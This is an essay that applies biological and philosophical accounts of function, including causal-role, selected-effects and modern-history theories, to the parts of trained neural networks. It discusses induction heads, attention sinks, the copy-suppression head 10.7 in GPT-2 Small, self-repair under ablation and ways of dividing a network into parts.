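# Biological accounts of function applied to the parts of trained neural networks

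## What a claim of function says, and what a network's parts are

In biology, a claim of function states what a part of a living thing is for. The heart, for example, is for pumping blood. Physiologists and doctors make such claims every day, but nobody designed the heart, and philosophers of biology have argued for more than sixty years about how the claims can be true. Researchers who study how artificial neural networks work internally now make claims of the same form. In their review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write that the field aims to describe the function of a network's components. They also point out that developers design only the training process, and that the network learns the rest. The same puzzle therefore arises for networks, whose parts are said to have functions although nobody designed them.

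The heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. Every healthy heart makes the noise as regularly as it pumps, and the noise is even useful, since a doctor can listen to it. Some fact must make pumping the function, and it cannot simply be that the heart pumps, because the heart also makes the noise.

A language model is a network that predicts the next word of a text. Researchers call some of its parts induction heads and say their function is to continue patterns that have already occurred in the text. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a text that has mentioned Michael Jordan. When the word "Michael" appears again, an induction head helps the model predict "Jordan" rather than "Jackson" or "Faraday". The same head also uses electricity, which warms the computer, and slows the model down a little.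 If continuing patterns is its function and warming the computer is not, there should be a fact that makes this true as well.

### The parts of a trained network

A neural network is a long calculation. A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A series of layers transforms these lists, and the last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. The network's adjustable numbers are called weights, and a large model has billions of them. A neuron is a small unit that multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative sums into zero.

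Attention heads carry information from one token to another. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, write out the standard formula. At position i in the text, a head computes a share α_ij for position i itself and for every position j before it. The shares are positive and sum to one. The head's output is then

z_i = Σ_j α_ij W v_j

where v_j is the list of numbers at position j and W is a table of weights. The network feeds this output back into the numbers at position i. "Attention" here means the shares and nothing else; no one need suppose that the head notices anything.

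An induction head depends on another head in an earlier layer. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes how the two work together on a text of the form A, B, …, A. At B, the earlier head attends to the previous token and writes into B's position the information that A came just before. At the second A, the induction head attends most to the position that carries this information, and the model predicts B. Heads that work together like this form a circuit, a set of connected components that carry out an identifiable computation. To find a circuit, researchers look for the smallest part of the network that is responsible for a given behaviour, according to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026).

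The last kind of part is the feature, which is a direction or pattern in the network's internal activity that represents some property of the input. Researchers turned to features because neurons had proved unsatisfactory as parts. Sharkey and colleagues report that single neurons respond to several different kinds of input, and that attention heads have the same problem. Anatomists can ask what the heart is for because they agree on where it ends, but someone who asks what neuron 512 is for may not have picked out a single part. Here, "component" covers all these candidates, from a single weight up to a circuit.

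Before training, the weights are random. Training lowers a number called the loss, which measures how wrong the outputs are. For a language model the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that in fact came next. At each step a procedure called backpropagation works out, for every weight at once, the slope of the loss: how much the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. Gradient descent then moves each weight w a little way against its slope,

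new w = w − η × slope

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. With w = 2, a slope of 0.5 and η = 0.1, the new weight is 1.95. Many training runs add weight decay, which also shaves a small fraction off every weight at every step. If the fraction is 1%, the weight in the example loses another 0.02 and ends at 1.93. A weight that makes no difference to the loss has a slope of zero, so decay is the only thing acting on it and it dwindles.

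Engineers usually save copies of the network, called checkpoints, during training. Researchers can use them to see when a component appeared. Training also tends to come in stages. Most of it is pre-training, on a very large body of general text. Fine-tuning is a shorter round on narrower material, such as examples of good answers to questions, and it can change which outputs give a low loss. A component that formed in pre-training may therefore have an effect that no longer helps after fine-tuning.

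### Three tests for a theory of function

In *What Biological Functions Are and Why They Matter*, the philosopher Justin Garson reports that when he asks biologists what functions are, they often answer that a trait's function is just what it does. He thinks this cannot be right because it fails two of the three tests that philosophers commonly set for an account of function.

One test of an account of function is whether it separates functions from lucky accidents. Noses help people breathe and also hold up glasses, but holding up glasses is not their function. Zebra stripes entertain tourists and, on the hypothesis that Garson prefers, keep off biting flies. Only keeping off flies is a candidate for their function.

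In networks, it can be hard to tell a function from a side effect, and attention sinks are a good example. An attention head's shares must sum to one, so a head with nothing relevant to read must still put its shares somewhere. In most trained language models they go to the first token, which is often a marker with no meaning of its own. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a measurement on a model with 15 billion weights, which gave 46.7% of its attention to the first token, averaged over all layers. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) sets out a widely discussed explanation that attributes the sink to the rule that the shares must sum to one. If that were the whole explanation, the sink would be a side effect of how the network is built, as the heart's noise is a side effect of how the heart is built.

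Barbero and colleagues think attention to the first token also helps keep tokens distinct. Every head that reads other tokens mixes their information, and after many layers the tokens become hard to tell apart. A head can slow this mixing by directing its attention to the first token, because it can then add almost nothing. They examined one such head in Gemma 7B. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head gives it nearly all its attention; otherwise the head attends to the opening marker, where the numbers it would copy are very small. They also changed one word of a prompt, for example "greatest" to "best", and found that the change spread much further through the network's internal numbers after they removed the opening marker. This is decent evidence of a useful effect, though removing the marker may disturb a model in other ways too.

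Their reason for expecting sinks to have a use is weaker. They argue that sinks must provide something important because they are widespread and arise from gradient descent without anybody building them in. The same reasoning would imply that heart sounds provide something important. A better argument is that their theory predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts, and they found both. Even this leaves open whether training produced the sinks *because* they slow the mixing.

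Another test concerns that "because". A theory of function should show how a function can explain why the part is there. In the book's first chapter, *The Strangeness of Functions*, Garson bases this on how biologists work. In "The function of zebra stripes", the biologist Tim Caro and his colleagues treated their hypotheses about function as hypotheses about what drove the evolution of the stripes, and they gathered records of where tsetse flies used to live. Those records would be irrelevant if the question were only what stripes do today. In a later paper, the same group asked why the giant panda is black and white, which Garson takes to be the same sort of question in other words.

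Interpretability research offers much less here. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) observes that the field has mostly described which mechanisms networks have learned, leaving plenty of room for work on how and why those mechanisms form. For example, someone can know every step by which an induction head continues a pattern without knowing why the network has an induction head.

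The remaining test is that a part must be able to fail at its function. A stomach that has shut down after a drug overdose cannot digest food, but digesting food is still its function, which is why a doctor calls the shutdown a failure. Philosophers call this the normativity of function, by which Garson means only that malfunction is possible. Suppose that a company rounds off a model's weights to make it cheaper to run, and that the rounding changes an induction head so that it copies the token before the one it used to copy. One engineer might call it a broken induction head, while another might call it a head that flawlessly copies a different token. If malfunction is real in networks, some fact other than the head's present behaviour must favour the first description, because that behaviour fits both.

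Not everyone accepts all three tests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised February 2026) calls them canonical in the current debate but denies that they are strict conditions of adequacy. Carl Hempel, who helped begin the modern debate, held that a function does not explain why a part is present and only seems to in hindsight. Robert Cummins rejected the demand for an account of malfunction. On his view, a heart that cannot circulate enough blood because it has a hole in it simply lacks that function. An account that fails a test can therefore still be useful, as long as nobody uses it to make claims it cannot support.

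### The complaints against teleology

Teleology explains a thing by the purpose it serves, and many scientists have wanted to be rid of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes its list of complaints from the biologist Ernst Mayr. Talk of purposes in nature seems to posit a life-force and to make future results the causes of present traits, and for both reasons it looks incompatible with explanation by mechanisms. It also seems to attribute minds to things that have none. The encyclopedia adds the complaint that nobody can test such claims.

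Some writers of the early twentieth century did believe in life-forces. Mayr (1992), in *The Idea of Teleology*, grants that the complaint was fair against them but denies that it applies to biologists who work in Darwin's tradition. Backward causation is the harder problem. Stripes cannot deter flies until the zebra has them, so it is hard to see how deterring flies could be the reason the zebra has stripes. Likewise, an induction head cannot lower the loss before it exists.

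A mind would explain how something can be present because of its effects without any cause running backward. *The Strangeness of Functions* gives the example of someone who swallows bacteria because they are good for digestion. The bacteria are in the gut because of what they do there, but the person's belief about that effect came before the swallowing. Some philosophers conclude that every function needs a designer. Alvin Plantinga infers from this that God exists, and Michael Ruse infers that biological functions are a useful fiction.

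Networks are a difficult case because they have designers. Engineers included attention heads so that information could pass between tokens, and the explanation given for the bacteria works well enough for that general purpose. It does not work for the induction head, because nobody chose to have that particular head continue patterns. The engineers supplied the head and a loss function, and training produced the behavior.

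The objection that talk of function implies a mind is also stronger for networks than for zebras, because the technical vocabulary for networks is already partly psychological. Heads are said to "attend", and models to "look back" in the text. Mayr avoided the words "purpose" and "intention" when he wrote about animals and plants, and his practice is worth copying. Psychological terms do no harm where a statement about weights and shares could replace them.

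A process can also reach an end state without that state being its function. *A Selection of Passages from Ernst Mayr* (Junger, 1993), a mailing-list post, quotes Mayr's example of a rock dropped into a well. Gravity brings the rock to rest at the bottom, but being there is not the rock's function. Likewise, settling at a low loss is not enough by itself to establish a function in a training run. To attribute a function without assuming teleology, an account must use causes that precede their effects and steps that are ordinary arithmetic on weights. It must not depend on what anyone wants the component to do, and it must make claims that an experiment could falsify.

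### Three families of account

On accounts of present contribution, a part's function is what it now adds to some capacity of the system that contains it. On historical accounts, a part's function is the effect that explains, through the part's past, why the part is there. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) applies this historical idea to language models by tying the function of a configuration of weights to its role in lowering the loss during training. On feedback accounts, function depends on a loop in which a part's effects regulate the system or help keep the part in existence.

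The evidence a researcher needs depends on which account of function they use. If the induction head's function is what it contributes now, they need experiments on the finished model, such as removing the head and measuring what gets worse. If its function depends on its history, they need the training checkpoints. If its function depends on feedback, they need evidence that the head's effect on the loss acts back on the head's own weights, and that those weights would drift or decay without that feedback.

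## Function as present contribution: what removing a part can show

Before 1975, most philosophers who wrote about function thought that naming a part's function explains why the part is present, and that a part performs its function by contributing to some activity or condition of the system around it. In *Functional analysis*, Cummins dropped the claim about presence and built his account on contribution.

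*Dispositionalism and dysfunction* quotes his definition, which starts with a system S that can do G. To explain how S does G, we break G down into simpler things that the parts of S can do, organized in a particular way. A part x has the function of doing F in S, relative to that analysis, if x can do F in S and the analysis accounts for G "appropriately and adequately" partly by relying on x's ability to do F.

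For the heart, G might be carrying oxygen around the body and F pumping blood. The heart's noise does not appear in a good explanation of how oxygen is carried, so making noise is not one of its functions relative to that analysis. For the induction head, G is predicting "Jordan" after the second "Michael", and F is copying the token that followed the first "Michael". The definition does not mention how the heart or the head came to exist. It does not mention goals either, which matters because the neuroscientist Romain Brette has argued that only a whole organism, not a part of its brain, can have a function. Barack and Jaegle (2019), in *Codes, Functions, and Causes*, reply that functions of Cummins's kind need no goals, and that biologists routinely give functions to organs.

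### Ablation and patching

Interpretability researchers mostly look for functions of this kind. Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total, and the model turns the final total into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. Tokens with higher logits are more probable. Because the total is a sum, researchers can calculate a head's direct effect, which is the amount it adds to a given token's logit without acting through later parts of the model. They can also ablate the head, run the rest of the model, and measure how much the logit changes.

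Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used both approaches on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads. They gave it unfinished sentences containing two names. In one, Mary and John go to a store, John gives a drink to someone, and the text stops before the recipient's name, which should be "Mary". They measured the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences, this difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

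There are several ways to remove a head. The crudest is to set its output to zero. Later parts may depend on the head's usual output, and Wang and colleagues found the results noisy. They instead replaced the output with its average over sentences of the same form that contained three unrelated names. This average keeps information about the sentence's grammar but not about which name occurred twice. In activation patching, researchers run the model on a second text and insert a part's output from that run into the run on the first text. Wang and colleagues limited the insertion to chosen routes through the model to measure a head's direct effect on the logits, apart from its effects through other heads.

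The resulting circuit has 26 heads. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, others keep later heads from attending to "John", and three "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output. This is very close to the analysis Cummins described, which breaks a complicated ability into simpler ones and assigns them to parts.

They also measured how adequate the analysis was. With everything outside the circuit ablated, the circuit reached 87% of the full model's score. It did worse on a second test, in which they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and searched for sets of heads that made the two scores differ. The largest gap was 3.09, against an original score of 3.56. So the circuit is enough to do most of the task, but the model contains other machinery for the task that the analysis leaves out.

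### Head 10.7

Two heads in GPT-2 Small seemed to work against the right answer. When Wang and colleagues patched the direct route from one of them, head 10.7 in layer 10, to the output, the model's preference for the right name increased. The head attends to names, as the name movers do, but it lowers the logit of whatever name it attends to. They called it a "negative name mover" and guessed that it might help the model hedge, because a confident wrong prediction incurs a very high loss.

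If G is preferring "Mary" to "John", head 10.7 has no function on Cummins's definition, because it only works against that preference. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) examined the same head on OpenWebText, an open recreation of GPT-2's training data, and found that its main activity there is to suppress copying. In the text "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" because the word has just occurred. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

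They tested this in three ways, beginning with the 5% of predictions that the head affected most. These accounted for half of the head's reduction in loss. In a sample of them, 80% met the definition of copy suppression: the earlier layers strongly predicted a token already in the text, the head attended to that token, and the head lowered that token's logit.

McDougall and colleagues then examined the weights without running any text. For 84.70% of the tokens in the model's vocabulary, if the head attended to the token, that token's own logit would be among the ten it lowered most. For 95.72% of tokens, if the model were about to predict the token, the head would attend to an earlier copy of it more than to any other token. The attention calculation used simplified inputs, and they acknowledge that it does not fully match how the head really operates.

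The last test is the most informative. They deleted everything the head does *except* copy suppression. Let D₁ be the average change in the model's predictions when they removed the head's whole direct effect, and D₂ the change when they kept only copy suppression. The share of the head's effect that copy suppression explains is then

1 − D₂/D₁ = 76.9%

so that D₂ was a little under a quarter of D₁. In the 1% of cases where removing the head changed the predictions most, the share was 88.1%. An ordinary ablation only establishes that a head matters. This one is evidence about which of its activities matters, although it leaves about a quarter of the effect unexplained, and McDougall and colleagues could not say exactly when or how strongly the head acts.

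The broader description also explains the narrower one. In the sentence about Mary and John, the name movers predict "Mary", which is already in the text, so the head suppresses it. Copy suppression also fits the head's behavior on repeated sequences of random tokens, where it opposes the induction pattern more strongly than any other head in the model. Someone who studied only that task would have called it an anti-induction head.

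McDougall and colleagues found similar heads in GPT-2 Medium and weaker cases in the Pythia family of models. The old label is still used, though. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), GPT-5 lists head 10.7 as a "negative name mover (subject suppressor)" in an answer about this circuit. The part in brackets is wrong because on this task the head suppresses the correct name, "Mary", not the subject, "John".

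### When removal changes little

Wang and colleagues expected that removing all three name movers would ruin the model's performance. The score fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they called backup name movers, began copying the name instead.

This result would be a problem for an older view of function. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation*, Ernest Nagel took a statement about the heart's function to mean that organisms with a circulation pump blood only if they have a heart. On this view, a function is a kind of necessary condition, and ablation is the right test for it. By that test the name movers have almost no function, although they do most of the copying in the undamaged model. Cummins's definition gives a more sensible answer, because an analysis of how the intact model arrives at "Mary" has to include the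 name movers, whatever happens when they are removed. Ablation therefore provides evidence about a part's function, but that evidence is sometimes poor.

Compensation of this kind is common. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a model with 7 billion weights as it completed factual statements, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated one layer at a time and compared the direct effects of the later layers before and after. Often a later attention layer contributed more after the ablation. Some late layers that had been lowering the logit of the model's top answer also lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the network, these changes together made up for about 70% of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suspected that compensation comes from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network so that it doesn't depend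 too much on any of them. But this model was trained without dropout, so something else must explain the compensation here.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) moved from whole layers to single heads, and from factual statements to general training text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit when a head is removed, minus the change in the head's direct effect on that logit. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit, and removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was partial and varied widely from one token to the next. On some tokens the model did better without the head.

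The term "self-repair" suggests that some parts have the function of standing in for others. Much of the effect probably has a duller cause. Before a model computes its logits, it divides the running total by a number S that grows with the size of the total. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so S falls to a new value S′ and everything that remains counts for more. Rushing and Nanda give the resulting change for a head with no later layers to respond to it:

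change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × old logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

If the old logit is 10, the removed head was adding 0.5, and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31. It falls by 0.19 less than the head's contribution, and this counts as self-repair even though no other part of the network behaves differently. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they regard the figure as a rough indication.

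Another cause is that a later part was cancelling some of the removed head's output. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the logit falls by only 0.3x. Similarly, head 10.7 suppresses copying by the name movers, so it has less to suppress once they are removed. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair in the name task to head 10.7 and a similar head in the next layer. Even the backup name movers may not be backups, since Rushing and Nanda report that these heads ordinarily move names in other kinds of text, which the original task did not show.

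Measuring only direct effects in an intact model can also mislead. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of the seven model families they studied, though not in GPT-2, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer wrote. They measured this by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two outputs in the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. Neighboring layers averaged about −0.2, and some pairs reached −0.4. When they changed how strongly one layer wrote, the next layer's correction changed with it. In these models, a head can have a large direct effect even though the next layer removes most of it. Understanding what a head contributes therefore requires the direct effect, the effect of ablation, and some account of why they differ.

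### More candidates than experiments

Neuroscientists have had a related problem for longer. Mace (2025), in *Function Ascription Practices in Circuit Interventions*, discusses the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus. Researchers marked the cells there that were active while mice explored a new place. Later they used light to activate those cells while shocking the mice somewhere else. The mice froze when they returned to the first place, even though they had never been shocked there. The researchers concluded that the cells store memories.

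Mace counts at least six functions that fit the result. The cells might store the whole memory, store part of it, or hold an index to a memory stored in the cortex. They might also keep similar memories apart, fill in a memory from a fragment, or adjust the activity of another structure that does one of these things. Further experiments can narrow the list. One group switched the cells off at different stages and found that mice needed them to acquire the fear but not to retrieve it, though without them the mice had trouble telling similar places apart. The researchers still had to decide in advance which functions to compare.

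Mace traces part of the difficulty to a lack of control, since nobody can hold the rest of a mouse's brain fixed while changing one part. Patching makes this possible in a neural network, but good candidate functions are still scarce. Although precise, the experiments on Mary and John could not have distinguished a head that opposes names from one that opposes copying in general. McDougall and colleagues could make that distinction because they had thought of copy suppression and then looked at much more varied text.

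Even with perfect control over a system, a researcher can end up far from the right answer about how it works. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) used a simulation of the chip from the Atari video game system, accurate down to each of its 3,510 transistors. They treated three classic games that the chip could run as its behaviors, then removed transistors one at a time and checked which games still ran. Some transistors mattered for only one game, and a neuroscientist with similar data might say that these transistors are *for* that game.

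A transistor is a switch, and nobody designed one for a particular game. Removing a transistor identifies an ability of the whole system that depends on it. Treating that ability as the transistor's function confuses, in Cummins's terms, the part's contribution (F) with the system's ability (G). The transistor contributes by switching a current in some small operation that one game uses and the others do not. The same mistake is easy to make with attention heads. If removing a head makes a model worse at French, that is not enough to show that the head's function is to process French.

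Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, thinks that artificial neural networks are a fairer test of neuroscience's methods than a microprocessor because they resemble brains more closely. One popular method relies on the assumption that a cell which responds strongly to something is important for processing it. Lindsay cites several studies of artificial networks in which this assumption was a poor guide, and in some of them strong selectivity in single units went with worse performance.

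### Which parts can have a function

The parts of the microprocessor were at least known, but it is less certain what the parts of a network are. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes superposition, the usual explanation of why neurons respond to unrelated things. A layer can represent more features than it has neurons if the features' directions are almost at right angles. Each neuron then takes part in many features, so it is a mistake to ask for *the* function of the neuron.

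Attention heads have clearer boundaries, but these can also be misleading. In the name circuit, induction heads provide a signal that other heads use to locate the first occurrence of "John", instead of supplying the next word. The same head can therefore have different functions in different analyses, which Cummins's definition allows.

This account also allows many kinds of parts. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) accept any unit or structure that serves to achieve a specific function, including circuits and patterns spread over many neurons. Williams and colleagues deny that there is a single correct way to divide a network and think researchers should judge a division by how well it supports explanation, prediction and intervention. This seems right, but it makes a claim of function depend on the choice of parts as well as the choice of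 G.

A common way to find features is to train a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that rewrites a layer's activity as a combination of a few patterns from a long list. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, trained one on the activity of an image classifier's neurons and another on their *contributions*, meaning how much each neuron's activity raised or lowered the network's leading answer. A very active neuron can contribute nothing. The two autoencoders found different patterns in the same network, and those based on contributions corresponded better to kinds of object.

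Melander and colleagues then removed the neurons that each method picked out for a given class of image. With the contribution patterns, they had to remove fewer neurons to destroy the network's ability to recognize that class. For black widow spiders, removing about 2% greatly impaired recognition while mostly sparing other classes. Experiments can therefore favor one division into parts over another, so the choice is not arbitrary, but it does depend on the purpose. The purpose here was to control the classifier's answers, and someone who wanted to know what information a layer holds might reasonably prefer the patterns in its activity.

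### Is present contribution enough?

Engineers could reply that none of this should worry them, since they choose the G they care about. Kästner and Crook argue that knowing how a network's parts work together lets people predict what it will do in new situations and make precise changes to it. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as a phone. Researchers had not predicted this from ordinary reliability tests. They then found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. With that finding, they could easily explain and anticipate the error without knowing how the neurons had formed.

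This is a good defense for a finished model that nobody will train further, because engineers mostly ask what a part of such a model does now, which is what Cummins's kind of function describes. Accepting this kind of function does not rule out others. Millikan (2021), whose own account is historical, thinks it pointless to argue over which analysis of function is the correct one, and counts Cummins's notion among those that seem useful to biology.

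Neander (2017), in *Functional analysis and the species design*, argues that even to explain how a body works, physiologists rely on an idea of what a part normally and properly does, which Cummins's definition does not contain. On that definition, a head that can no longer copy the right token lacks the function, like the heart with a hole in it. Mace adopts a causal-role account and still counts failure to perform the role as dysfunction, but that requires a standard beyond the part's present abilities. An engineer can supply one by deciding what the head should do, and the malfunction is then relative to the engineer's wishes.

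The remaining disagreement is about whether a function can help explain why a part exists. Cummins thought it could not, but *Functional Analysis and Etiology* argues that it can, even for parts that evolved. The question matters in practice for networks because an engineer about to fine-tune a model may want to know whether head 10.7 will keep suppressing copies afterwards. That depends on what produced the head and what keeps its weights as they are. McDougall and colleagues, who explained more than three quarters of what the head does, say they do not know why language models form such heads.

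## Function as the effect that explains why a part is there

To say why language models form heads like 10.7, someone would have to connect what such a head does with the fact that it exists. The philosopher Larry Wright proposed a general way to do this in 1973, in an article that Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credits with reorienting the whole debate. On Wright's definition, the function of X is Z when two things are true:

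- X is there because it does Z, and
- Z is a consequence of X's being there.

Wright meant his account to cover artifacts as well as organisms. In *Function and Teleology*, Garson gives the example of windshield wipers, which are on the car because they clear water, since the manufacturer put them there for that reason. The second condition excludes cases like Mayr's rock in the well. The rock is at the bottom because it sinks, but its sinking is not a consequence of its being at the bottom.

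### How past effects do the explaining

Wright's first condition does not require backward causation, despite how it sounds, because the word "it" can refer to earlier parts of the same kind. The hearts of earlier zebras pumped blood, which helped those zebras survive and breed. Their foals inherited the genes for building such hearts, and after many generations those genes built the heart of a zebra alive today. This heart's existence is explained by the pumping of earlier hearts rather than its own, so every cause comes before its effect.

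In Garson's more general description, a thing X does Y at one time, and because of this, X either continues to exist or produces more things of its kind, which do Y later. Wright called such a causal history a consequence-etiology. Hearts fit the version with reproduction. An induction head has no parents or offspring, so it could only fit the version in which a thing continues to exist. The head's effect on the loss at step 5,000 may help explain its weights at step 5,001, but not its weights at step 4,999.

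### The leaking hose

In 1976 Christopher Boorse showed that Wright's definition counts too many effects as functions. Suppose a laboratory hose springs a leak and gives off a noxious chemical. Anyone who tries to mend the hose passes out, so the leak remains. The leak is there because it knocks people out, and knocking people out is a consequence of the leak's being there, but nobody thinks this is the leak's function. Boorse's other example was obesity, which can make a person sedentary and so keep the person obese.

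Neural networks contain something very like the hose. In a network whose neurons turn negative sums into zero, a neuron can end up with weights that make its sum negative for every input, so it always outputs zero. The gradient of the loss with respect to those weights is then also zero. Without weight decay, training doesn't change the weights as long as the neuron's inputs stay much the same. The neuron keeps outputting zero because doing so prevents training from correcting its weights, so by Wright's definition, outputting zero would be its function.

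Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander responded with the selected-effects theory, which requires a history of selection. *Function Without Purpose* (Amundson and Lauder, 1994) quotes Neander's definition. Roughly, a part's function is whatever parts of its type did that contributed to the fitness of the organism's ancestors and caused natural selection to favor the genes for that part. The leak in the hose has no function under this theory because selection needs alternatives, and the leak wasn't selected from among other leaks for being better at knocking out scientists. Making noise isn't a function of the heart either. If a doctor hears something wrong and saves the patient, the noise partly explains why that heart is still there, but natural selection never favored hearts for being noisy.

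*In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) emphasizes copying. A thing has a function if it is a copy of earlier things that performed that function and it exists partly because they did. Millikan adds "derived" functions for new things made by a device that already has a function. Capraru, in *Teleological functional explanations*, explains this with Millikan's example of a chameleon on a shade of green that none of its ancestors encountered. Its skin pattern is new, but the mechanism that produces it has the function of hiding chameleons, and normally does this by producing matching patterns.

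Because a part's history determines its function, a part can have a function that it cannot perform. Millikan mentions a can opener that won't open cans and a diseased heart that cannot pump. Cummins's definition could not account for such cases. The historical account would also settle the two engineers' argument about the induction head that copies the wrong token after rounding. The head is broken if training kept it because it copied the right token.

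Garson reports an example that the selection requirement excludes. A gene variant spreads through a small population by chance, and then the environment changes so that nobody can survive without it. The variant's effect explains why the population still exists, but there was no selection because no alternative was left. David Buller therefore distinguished a strong theory, which requires selection, from a weak one, which requires only that the effect contributed to fitness and so to the part's own reproduction. The choice between these theories matters for neural networks because a training run usually produces one network rather than a population of competitors. Garson has since extended the strong theory to selection among parts within one lifetime, such as connections in a growing brain.

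### Selection of a thing and selection for a property

Elliott Sober drew another distinction, between selection *of* and selection *for*, using a toy that sorts balls by size. Only the smallest balls, which are all green, fall through to the bottom. The toy selects green balls, but it selects *for* smallness, because a ball gets through the holes by being small. Repainting the balls would not change which ones reach the bottom.

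Heart muscle is red, and animals inherit the color as reliably as they inherit the ability to pump. Natural selection favored red hearts because they pump blood, not because they are red. Small changes in DNA that leave the protein unchanged can spread in the same way when they sit inside a useful gene. Amundson and Lauder quote Sober's definition of an adaptation, which excludes traits that spread this way. Under that definition, a trait is an adaptation for a task if it became common because it gave an advantage by helping with that task. They point out that being an adaptation for a task is the same as having that task as a selected-effects function.

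The distinction clearly excludes warming the computer from the induction head's functions. The loss depends only on the network's outputs, so the heat cannot have affected which weights training kept. Two effects are harder to separate when both reach the outputs. If a head helps with repeated names and with repeated lines of code, every training step that strengthened it may have helped with both. To separate them, a researcher would have to change one while holding the other fixed, as someone could separate size from color by painting the balls.

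### How functions lapse and change

The cave fish *Phreatichthys andruzzii* has a small cyst where its ancestors had eyes. Garson calls this a vestige, not a defective eye. The theory as stated so far would wrongly count it as a defective eye, because seeing helped the fish's distant ancestors survive and is therefore part of the reason the cyst exists. The same problem arises with ostrich wings and flight.

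Parts can also acquire new uses. In 1982 Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba introduced the term "exaptation" for a trait that evolved for one use, or for none, and was later co-opted for another. Garson gives the example of *Dalechampia*, a genus of plants that probably first secreted resin as a defense against herbivores and later used it to reward pollinators. Fossils suggest that feathers, the best-known case, first kept dinosaurs warm and that selection later reshaped them for flight (García-Valdecasas and Deacon, 2023, *Biological functions are causes, not effects*).

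Peter Godfrey-Smith's 1994 answer was to count only recent selection. On his "modern history" theory, a part's function is the effect that explains why selection has recently maintained it, regardless of what first produced it. Flight is therefore no longer a function of ostrich wings, and rewarding pollinators is now a function of the resin.

Paul Griffiths defined "recent" by how long a useless trait could last before it would be expected to shrink, given the mutation rate and population size. A trait that has not helped by doing F for that long is a vestige with respect to F. Weight decay gives networks a rough equivalent, since it shrinks weights that the training gradients don't maintain. If decay removes 1% of such a weight at each step, the weight halves in about 69 steps. At 0.003% per step, halving takes about 23,000 steps.

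Capraru raises two objections to Griffiths's definition. The first is that a useless trait may fail to shrink because its gene also does something useful elsewhere. This objection is fair, and it applies to a weight that serves several features at once. Capraru also questions why the mutation rate should matter to whether a trait has lost its function. It matters because it determines how long a part can last without being maintained. Only after that time is the part's survival evidence that something has maintained it, and a function is supposed to explain that survival.

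Another problem is that a trait may not have been under recent selection. Philip Kitcher imagined moths whose wing pattern has long camouflaged them. A few moths with better patterns appear, but insecticide kills them. The old pattern has survived by luck, yet camouflage still seems to be its function. In *The Continuing Usefulness Account of Proper Function*, Schwartz (2002) argues that many ordinary functions may be in this position, because populations lack variation or because selection maintained the trait for other effects. He proposes to count continued usefulness instead of recent selection. Godfrey-Smith accepted that if inertia keeps most traits in place, many statements about function are false. This is less of a problem for trained networks, because backpropagation computes how the loss changes with each weight, whether or not a rival network exists.

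### Harvey's discovery

William Harvey wrote in 1628 that the heart's function is to circulate the blood, more than two centuries before Darwin published his theory of natural selection. If "function" means selected effect, it seems Harvey either meant something else by the word or was right by luck.

Millikan replies that she is defining what a function is, not what people have in mind when they use the word. Chemists similarly define gold as the element with atomic number 79. People recognized gold before they knew about atomic numbers, and Harvey could recognize a function without knowing what makes it one. Neander, in *Functions as Selected Effects*, instead treats the theory as an analysis of a concept, but the concept is that of modern biologists, so Harvey's beliefs are irrelevant.

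Neander's reply is riskier than Millikan's because it depends on how biologists talk. Niko Tinbergen, a founder of the study of animal behavior, listed a behavior's survival value and its evolution as separate questions, and he used "function" for survival value. Millikan's reply is compatible with this usage. She compares a part's present usefulness and complexity to the color of litmus paper, which is a reliable sign of acidity but not acidity itself.

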